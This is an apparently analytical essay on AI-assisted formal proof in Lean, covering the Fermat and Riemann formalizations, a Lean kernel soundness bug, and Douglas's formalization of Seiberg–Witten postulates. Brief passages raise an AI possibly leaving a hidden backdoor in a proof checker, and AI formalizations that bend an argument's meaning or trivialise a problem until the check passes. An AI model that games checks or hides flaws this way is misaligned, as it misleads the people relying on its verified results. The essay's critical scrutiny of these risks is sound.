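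They first reply that applied mathematics, statistics and computer science have all become more rigorous, with theoretical physics as one of the few exceptions. Outside the exploratory phase of research, researchers seem to choose rigor when other things are equal, so they should choose formalization too once it becomes easy. This reply is weak against the objection as stated, because those fields became more rigorous when informal reasoning was unreliable, and their history can't settle what people would do if it were reliable.

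The second reply compares formalization to compiling a program. An interpreter translates code while it runs, which suits small, short-lived projects. A compiler translates everything in advance, which requires a more rigid language but catches many problems early and makes the program run faster. Formalization likewise verifies results up front, so nobody has to repeat the checks. Douglas and colleagues conclude that it will be most useful in large theories under long development, such as quantum field theory. An infallible informal reasoner wouldn't need to repeat its checks either, so the analogy doesn't show that formal proofs would still be necessary with such a reasoner. It works better for definitions, because the many contributors to a large theory must all mean the same thing by a term, however good their reasoning is. The analogy also implies that a result nobody will build on may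 not be worth formalizing.

Krippendorf and colleagues seem to give a better answer. If a claim has been stated faithfully and its proof checked, confidence in the reasoning doesn't depend on the reliability of the AI that produced it. Evidence that a model never errs would have to come from checking a great many of its arguments by some other means. Formal proof may also help the model itself. In *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Anthropic reports that its model Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test hypotheses while it looks for new results, much as it uses numerical simulations.

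### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

In March, Douglas and colleagues expected the difficulty of theorem proving and the gaps in its libraries to be largely solved over the next few years, in line with Douglas's earlier date of 2030. They also thought that "perhaps by 2027" people would give coding agents an informal statement and the agents would do all the work.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced on 4 September 2026, came close to the second forecast. The theorem says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a multi-year effort to formalize a proof in Lean. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude's run began on 7 August and took about 11 days.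 The run produced 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. By comparison, Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

Dozens of agents worked in parallel. In the first attempts they lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. The platform keeps a graph of which theorem statements depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next. It stores statements separately from proofs, which speeds up compilation, and attaches a plain-language description to each statement so that agents can find and reuse it. Peng's mathematical input consisted of occasional instructions about priorities, such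 as asking the agents to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon.

The agents also had a published proof to follow, Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument. That fits what Douglas and colleagues had seen in March, when agents were much better at formalizing known arguments than at finding new ones. That limit no longer held after 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was found with Claude and released as a Lean library of 17 million lines. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

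Ordinary researchers benefited too. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can verify their own papers. Using three personal subscriptions, Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. By the end of 2026, then, people with access to the best models had mostly overcome the difficulty of theorem proving, which Douglas had expected to be largely solved by 2030.

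The forecast about libraries is harder to judge. Missing definitions no longer stop a well-funded project, because the agents write whatever they need. But the Riemann library depends directly only on Mathlib, so it doesn't import any of the 13 million lines written for Fermat. Each project filled the gaps for itself, which Douglas and colleagues wanted shared standards to prevent.

### What the certificate covers

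In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), posted on the blog Xena eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard discussed how much a reader should conclude from the words "checked in Lean". He proposed four questions: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the proof valid?

A wrong statement can look right. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles, even though it is false and so cannot be proved.

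For the Riemann hypothesis, all four answers were yes. Mathlib already contained a definition that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit the proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out. Dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported proof. Two independent programs confirmed that the proved theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several proof checkers accepted the export.

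Other theorems are much harder to judge because Mathlib lacks the concepts needed to state them. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. To check its statement, someone would have to read around 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement's correctness was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, which is still unproved, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Gaps in the shared library therefore add to the definitions that people have to trust, even when AI can fill those gaps in a few days.

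Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

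A formal proof can also differ from the written proof beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI can change the meaning of an argument until Lean accepts it, so a successful check may be no evidence that the original text is correct. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its prose proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem of the usual kind, including the halting problem. That theorem concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often translations fail in practice. The mismatch does not cast doubt on a formally proved theorem whose statement is right, but it matters to anyone who reads the prose to learn why the theorem is true.

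### Trusting the checker

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof, which weakened the claim that a computer can "reliably certify" proofs. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean lets users define a new type that refers to itself inside another type. If that other type had a parameter its constructors never used, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it. A meaningless expression in that position could lead to a contradiction, which made the "disproof" possible.

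An independent checker called nanoda should have caught this, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that made it miss the problem. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. A specialized AI from OpenAI then found more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught them all.

By October Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under heavy human supervision. De Moura notes that a bug in Lean's compiler could still undermine it, so the developers also made a version in another programming language, Rust.

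Hales values mathematics above all for its reliability, and finds the use of AI in these repairs troubling. According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese article on the debate, he asks how anyone could prove that an AI which scanned the kernel for bugs left no hidden flaw or backdoor. The Riemann proof shows why the question is fair, since Claude helped find the proof and also wrote con-leche, one of the kernels that accepted it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who published *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), ran his checks with Claude Code.

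A deliberate flaw would still have had to fool nanoda and several other checkers that outsiders wrote in different languages, and also the dozens of people who rebuilt the library, so an error in this proof is very unlikely. The Collatz episode is a warning for results that get less attention, because two checkers failed on the same file and people took several days to find out why.

Friedman's objection would stand even if the software were perfect. In his essay Proofs and Prompts, he writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between someone making a claim and a skeptic who resists it. Lean automates the skeptic's role, but mathematicians also use skepticism to test and correct their own mental pictures, and a certificate from Lean does not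 do that for them.

Friedman is right about what a certificate leaves out, but calling it an appeal to authority understates how it differs from trusting an expert, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check with a checker of their choice. Mathematicians also routinely rely on published theorems whose proofs they have never read. Douglas and colleagues described being convinced as only a first step toward understanding. On 22 November KIberblick reported that nobody had yet understood the Riemann proof.

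### The cost of haste

Calls to formalize everything at once soon followed. In September Jared Lichtman launched a project to translate "all known math into formal code" and asked people to imagine the next trillion lines. At 50,000 formal lines per textbook, a trillion lines would equal 20 million textbooks, so the line count is a poor measure of how much mathematics the code would contain.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support that goal but warn that pursuing it badly could set the field back decades. They argue that a formal proof nobody uses is worth little, especially when nobody doubted the theorem. Their main example is from February 2026, when the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a project on Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing theorems before the original team had finished. The team found that cleaning up the generated code was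 more trouble than starting again, so they discarded it and did the work properly, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and his coauthors expect Claude's Fermat code to have little lasting value either. Buzzard, who had told Anthropic that such code was now "robust enough to be built upon", kept his own Fermat project going.

Those two judgments are compatible. Claude's agents built thousands of theorems on top of one another, but people need code organized around concepts they want to reuse. Kim Morrison, who co-wrote the post, also complained that the first version of the free-field code wasn't organized this way.

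The sphere-packing case is good evidence that hasty code can be useless, but weaker evidence of lasting damage, because the team could discard the code and carry on. Avigad and colleagues fear that a huge, poor library would discourage people from making a good one and disrupt the norms that research depends on. Falling costs weaken this prediction somewhat, since a bad library would also be cheaper to replace, though replacement gets harder once other work depends on its definitions. Avigad and colleagues want people, AI systems and Lean to work together on a comprehensive, high-quality library, which is close to what Douglas and colleagues hoped for. The two groups differ mostly over how much human review such a library needs.

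Harvard's CMSA, where Douglas works, brought together 32 mathematicians on 22 and 23 October to discuss how research should adapt to AI. Its *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding how reusable libraries are built and maintained. It also proposes giving credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. Authors should understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for the claims, even when the work has been checked formally or by AI.

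## Checking physics that has no rigorous proof, July 2026 onward

Physicists accept most results in theoretical physics because several arguments lead to the same answer, though none of the arguments is a proof. In July 2026 Douglas proposed a way to use Lean on such results and tried it on a famous one, the Seiberg–Witten solution. He made the same case in *Validation of AI-generated results in theoretical physics*, a companion talk at the machine-learning conference ICML.

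Douglas starts from what he sees as the characteristic error in AI-written physics, an assumption that the model has invented or dropped. Checking the algebra doesn't catch it, because each line can still follow from the one before. Referees can miss such errors too. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Peter Woit recounts that *Physics Letters B* published an article based on original work by GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim took a while to realize that it was nonsense. He warned of papers that pass peer review "because they look technically correct".

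Douglas's remedy is to write every physical assumption as a precise, named statement and have Lean check what follows from those statements. This takes up his 2019 question of whether formalization could start from something other than the foundations of mathematics.

### What Seiberg and Witten found

In 1994 Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten studied a supersymmetric relative of the theory of the strong force, called N = 2 super-Yang–Mills theory, with gauge group SU(2). This theory has a continuous family of lowest-energy states, or vacua, labeled by a complex number u. In almost every vacuum, the low-energy physics resembles electromagnetism, with interactions described by a single complex number τ = θ/2π + 4πi/g², where g is the coupling strength and θ is an angle. Perturbation theory, which expands in powers of g, gives τ only when u is large. Seiberg and Witten gave an exact formula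 for τ at every u.

They assigned each vacuum a curve, which can be written as y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴, where Λ is the energy scale at which the interactions become strong. Over the complex numbers the curve is a surface shaped like a doughnut, and τ(u) is a ratio of integrals around its two independent loops. At u = Λ² and u = −Λ² one loop shrinks to a point. A magnetic monopole becomes massless in one of these vacua, and a dyon, which carries both electric and magnetic charge, becomes massless in the other.

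A proof from first principles would require constructing the interacting theory in four dimensions, which Douglas considered out of reach in July. OpenAI's later existence proof for quantum Yang–Mills theory casts some doubt on that judgment. But the supersymmetric theory has additional kinds of particles, and proving that it exists would not by itself give τ(u). Physicists trust the formula because three independent calculations agree: perturbation theory at weak coupling, a sum over field configurations called instantons, and the integrals on the curve.

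### Postulates in the theorem, mathematics in the axioms

Douglas's method begins with a dictionary from physical terms to mathematical objects. A vacuum is a point in the complex plane with ±Λ² removed, and the coupling is a function whose imaginary part is always positive. A particle becoming massless means that a certain combination of the integrals tends to zero. Switching between electric and magnetic descriptions means multiplying by a matrix of integers.

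He then states the physical assumptions in this vocabulary. The code's page in Lean's package registry, Reservoir's *seiberg-witten*, lists eight physical postulates, which in outline are:

| Postulate | Content |
|---|---|
| H0, carrier | The low-energy theory has coordinates a and a_D, a coupling τ, and a lattice of electric and magnetic charges |
| H1, special geometry | One holomorphic function F, the prepotential, gives a_D = ∂F/∂a and τ = ∂²F/∂a², and the imaginary part of τ is positive |
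| H2, singularities | The description breaks down where a charged particle becomes massless |
| H3, monodromy | A path around such a point relabels the charges in a way that depends on the massless particle's charge |
| H4, duality | Descriptions of overlapping regions differ by a relabeling of charges |
| H5, R-symmetry | A discrete symmetry maps the singular points to one another |
| H6, weak coupling | F is a known classical and one-loop part plus a series of instanton corrections |
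| H7, change of scale | Changing Λ rescales the theory, and shifting θ by a full turn only relabels charges |

The postulates are definitions in Lean, and a theorem that needs one takes it as a hypothesis. By contrast, when Mathlib lacks a classical mathematical theorem, Douglas declares it as an axiom, as the free-field group did at first with Minlos' theorem.

For the main SU(2) result, `sw_su2_unique`, the command `#print axioms` lists Lean's three standard axioms and two facts from classical function theory. It lists no physics, because it reports only declared axioms and ignores hypotheses. Douglas's summary, that the prover can report exactly which assumptions a result used, is therefore true of the mathematics but too generous for the physics. To find the postulates, someone has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it. An extreme case makes this plain:

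```lean
theorem assumed (P : Prop) (h : P) : P := h
#print axioms assumed
-- 'assumed' does not depend on any axioms
```

The theorem assumes P and concludes P, and its list of axioms is empty.

Douglas's own code has a less trivial case, an axiom called `periodRigidityAxiom` that he declares for the larger gauge groups SU(N). One of its clauses says that any two theories satisfying the postulates on a connected overlap agree up to a relabeling of charges. The SU(N) uniqueness theorem has the same content, so its proof just extracts that clause. `#print axioms` lists the axiom as a dependency of this theorem. Another version of the theorem takes the same package of clauses as a hypothesis, and for that version `#print axioms` lists only the three standard axioms. Anyone who compared the two lists without reading the theorem statements could wrongly conclude that the second version assumes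 less. Douglas openly calls the SU(N) part an axiomatized skeleton and leaves it for future work.

### Why only one coupling fits

The SU(2) theorem has more content, stating that the coupling τ(u) is unique up to a relabeling of charges. The argument uses a classical function λ, which never takes the values 0 or 1. Integer relabelings of τ in the group Γ(2) leave λ unchanged. A path around a singular point changes τ by one of these relabelings, so J(u) = λ(τ(u)) has only one value at each u.

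The postulates about massless particles and weak coupling imply that J tends to 1 at u = Λ², becomes infinite at u = −Λ², and tends to 0 as u grows. Since J has no other zeros or infinities, it must be (2Λ²/(u + Λ²))ᵏ for some positive whole number k. If k were 2, J would also equal 1 at u = −3Λ², an ordinary vacuum where λ can't take that value. Higher powers fail in the same way, so k = 1 and λ(τ(u)) = 2Λ²/(u + Λ²). Lean checks this derivation without any added axiom.

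Two couplings that satisfy this equation agree near any given point up to a Γ(2) relabeling. A standard theorem about holomorphic functions then extends the agreement across a connected region. Douglas takes both the local agreement and the covering property of λ that underlies it as axioms.

`sw_su2_unique` covers only this last step, because its hypothesis already contains the formula for λ(τ(u)). Douglas writes that none of his axioms resembles the theorems it supports, but the axiom of local agreement is close to this theorem. The physics enters in the earlier theorems, which derive the formula from the behavior at the three points, so any evidence that the postulates contribute to the result would be there.

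Douglas also proves that there is exactly one monopole–dyon pair, which Seiberg and Witten had assumed. The proof applies to a class of algebraic curves. Each curve degenerates at 12ℓ − 10 points, where ℓ is a positive whole number that describes the curve's behavior at infinity. The count could therefore be 2, 14, 26 and so on, and Douglas gives an explicit polynomial with 14 such points. H7 excludes every value except ℓ = 1, which leaves the two points ±Λ².

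### The beta function

A theory's beta function describes how its coupling changes with energy. Douglas's code defines the coupling as τ(u) = iK(1 − m)/K(m), where m = 2Λ²/(u + Λ²) and K is the complete elliptic integral. When u is large, m is small, so K(m) is close to π/2 and K(1 − m) is close to ½ ln(16/m). This makes τ approximately (i/π) ln(8u/Λ²), and u dτ/du tends to i/π.

In the dictionary that translates this into physics, the imaginary part of τ is 4π/g², and u grows as the square of the energy scale a. So 4π/g² grows like (2/π) ln a, which gives β(g) = −g³/4π². The coupling weakens at high energy, exactly as one-loop perturbation theory predicts.

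Lean proves the limit i/π. For the explicit coupling, the proof's only axiom beyond Lean's standard three is Jacobi's inversion theorem, which relates elliptic integrals to theta functions. The formula for τ(u) is a definition, and Lean cannot confirm the assumptions that this τ describes the gauge theory and that u measures energy squared. The limit is still a useful test because the calculation starts from elliptic integrals. Deriving the beta function from H6 would have been circular, since H6 already contains the one-loop logarithm.

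An earlier version of the theorem, `betaFunction_weakCoupling`, needed only the three standard axioms. It stated that something with the right logarithmic behavior existed, but a review found that the statement did not connect it to the Seiberg–Witten curve. Douglas added the version for the explicit coupling to fix this.

### Postulates that excluded nothing, or too much

Several of the postulates were wrong at first. In Douglas's earliest attempt, τ had a single value at each u. He learned from an outside review that such a function would have to be constant, which describes a theory without interactions. He changed the definitions so that τ could have a new value after u goes around a singular point.

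H6 failed in the opposite way, because it excluded nothing. In the SU(2) theory the instanton corrections to F have the form c₁(a)Λ⁴ + c₂(a)Λ⁸ + …, and H6 originally required only that holomorphic coefficients exist. For a fixed Λ, anyone could take an arbitrary F, subtract the classical and one-loop part, divide by Λ⁴ and call the result c₁. H6 had left out the physical requirement that the coefficients don't depend on Λ. Douglas expressed this requirement as a scaling rule, c_k(ta) = t^(2−4k) c_k(a), which forces c₁ to be a constant divided by a². He concluded more generally that anyone who postulates that something exists should ask what prevents it from being constructed backward from the thing the postulate is supposed to constrain.

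The repaired version seems too restrictive. The definition printed in the paper's appendix also requires each coefficient to be differentiable at every a, including a = 0, where 1/a² is infinite. Only the zero function meets both conditions. H6 would then rule out all instanton corrections and exclude the actual Seiberg–Witten solution, in which c₁ is not zero. Requiring differentiability only where a ≠ 0 would solve the problem for SU(2). The SU(2) uniqueness theorem doesn't use this clause and is unaffected, but the SU(N) statements assume it.

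Douglas found a loose phrase in the physics literature when he tried to verify his first version of H5, which no SU(2) theory could have satisfied. Textbooks describe a symmetry of order 2N acting on the vacua, which would be order 4 for SU(2). But the symmetry acts on the vacua as u → −u, and doing that twice restores every point, so its order there is 2. It has order 4 only on the underlying field φ, because u is proportional to φ².

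### How Douglas checked the assumptions

Douglas relied heavily on Claude to write the code and the paper, and used Gemini and Codex for cross-checking and review. Jeremy Avigad and Sergey Cherkis read the manuscript. According to Reservoir, the Lean developers' comparison program replayed the main proofs through the kernel on 7 July 2026 and confirmed which axioms they use.

Douglas checked the assumptions themselves with separate Python programs that evaluated formulas to between 30 and 40 digits. The programs made 278 checks in nine sets of tests. One set found the formula for m(u) by computing the integrals on the curve and comparing them with six candidates. The tests exposed two mistakes in the checking programs, one of them a factor of two, but did not contradict the Lean code.

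Numerical checks can miss flaws in axioms. A proposed group of axioms about elliptic integrals passed 62 checks at 40 digits, but an AI reviewer told to look for faults rejected it. One axiom guaranteed a suitable value at each point but not a holomorphic function connecting the values, and another did not specify which relabeling belonged to which singular point. The intended theorems therefore could not be derived from these axioms. Douglas corrected them and had them reviewed again before adopting them.

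Five mathematical axioms, all textbook results, remain in the SU(2) part: the two behind uniqueness, Jacobi's inversion theorem, and two identities for theta functions. Douglas chose to keep them because he wanted a trusted base of standard results rather than an empty one. Given that Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, these gaps are probably small. The SU(N) axiom is a much larger gap, because proving it would take a theory of how integrals vary across a family of curves, which Lean does not yet have.

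### When the physics moves into the hypothesis

Krippendorf and colleagues stress that a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the statement is faithful or the assumptions are appropriate. They also warn about theorems that are named after a physical law but are proved merely by unfolding a definition that already contains the law.

In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) measured how often translations go wrong in this way. Over a month, and for about $50, one physicist used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 to formalize 200 university problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. All 200 compiled, because the procedure kept revising the code until it did. But GPT-4.1-mini judged that only 72% preserved the logic of the original problem, the lowest share among the seven datasets compared.

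In one problem, a student has to find the energy of a charge q at distance r relative to its value at infinity, where the electric potential φ is zero. The solution on paper evaluates an integral through space. The Lean version assumed the relation between energy and potential, so the proof only had to show that x − 0 = x. Meadows and colleagues found that about a quarter of the formalizations replaced a calculation with abstract algebra this way. In more than three quarters of the quantum mechanics problems, the code replaced physical objects with simpler ones. One proof represented a quantum state, a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, as a single complex number.

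The 72% is a rough figure. GPT-4.1-mini judged that 76.5% of the translations GPT-5.1 made without the physicist's help preserved the logic, while a smaller model accepted 28%. The systems also date from 2025, and Mathlib had no direct support for vector calculus or the notation of quantum mechanics, so the code tended to use substitutes. Better models and libraries should reduce the problem, but compiling a translation still won't show whether it preserves the logic. Kimina, a small model built for autoformalization, got 51.5% of its translations to compile on the first attempt, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.1, but preserved the logic in only 10.5%.

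In an April 2026 talk listed on PIRSA, the Perimeter Institute's seminar archive, Alex Meiburg likewise argued that definitions, more than proofs, are becoming the obstacle to AI-assisted physics.

Douglas's method guards well against the x − 0 = x problem, provided someone reads the postulates. They have names and stated physical meanings, and he tested some of them against candidates that ought to fail, such as the k = 2 formula. The uniqueness argument also derives an exact formula from three qualitative limits, so it does more than rearrange its hypotheses.

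It is less certain that the postulates are consistent. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that deriving consequences from hypotheses does not show that any model satisfies them. A theorem whose hypotheses contradict one another applies to nothing. Douglas has constructed the SU(2) coupling and proved many of its expected properties. He has not yet constructed the prepotential or verified H3 for this solution, so no single object in the code is known to satisfy all eight postulates. Constructing one would expose mistakes like the apparent fault in H6.

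A related calculation had the same weakness. Adding one type of matter particle produces a special vacuum where electrically and magnetically charged particles become massless together. Philip Argyres and Douglas discovered this kind of vacuum in the 1990s. At u = ¾Λ², with the particle's mass parameter set to −¾Λ, the curve's equation becomes y² = (x + ½Λ)³(x − ³⁄₂Λ), and the cubed factor marks the special point. Lean confirms this by algebra. But to show that the point fits the general definition, Douglas used an artificial example instead of the true solution. The example satisfied his conditions, so, as he acknowledges, they don't yet single out the real theory.

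AI models did most of Douglas's reviews for faithfulness. Krippendorf and colleagues argue that an AI reviewer only shifts the question from whether a formalization is faithful to whether one trusts the reviewer. They think AI can help more by writing unit tests for definitions, like those in the free-field project. Trust in a definition also grows as other people build on it, which takes time. Tooby-Smith had already pressed the free-field group on reusable design, which is needed here too.

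It is up to physicists to determine whether the postulates are true of nature, or even of the gauge theory. Douglas chose a result that nobody seriously doubts, so his trial shows that the method can organize a trusted argument, but not how often it would catch an invented assumption in a new AI-written paper. There is some evidence that formalization can find errors in published physics. Krippendorf and colleagues cite a widely used 2006 condition for the stability of a model with two Higgs fields, which turned out to miss edge cases when Tooby-Smith formalized it.

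Douglas wants to shorten the list of assumptions as well as check it. H2 relies on the bound M ≥ |Z|, where M is a particle's mass and Z depends on its charges. The bound follows from the supersymmetry algebra by finite-dimensional linear algebra, because a certain matrix has eigenvalues M + |Z| and M − |Z|, and neither can be negative. Mathlib already has the tools to prove this. Douglas is also working on a standard set of postulates for quantum field theory, so that new papers could cite assumptions that others have already examined.
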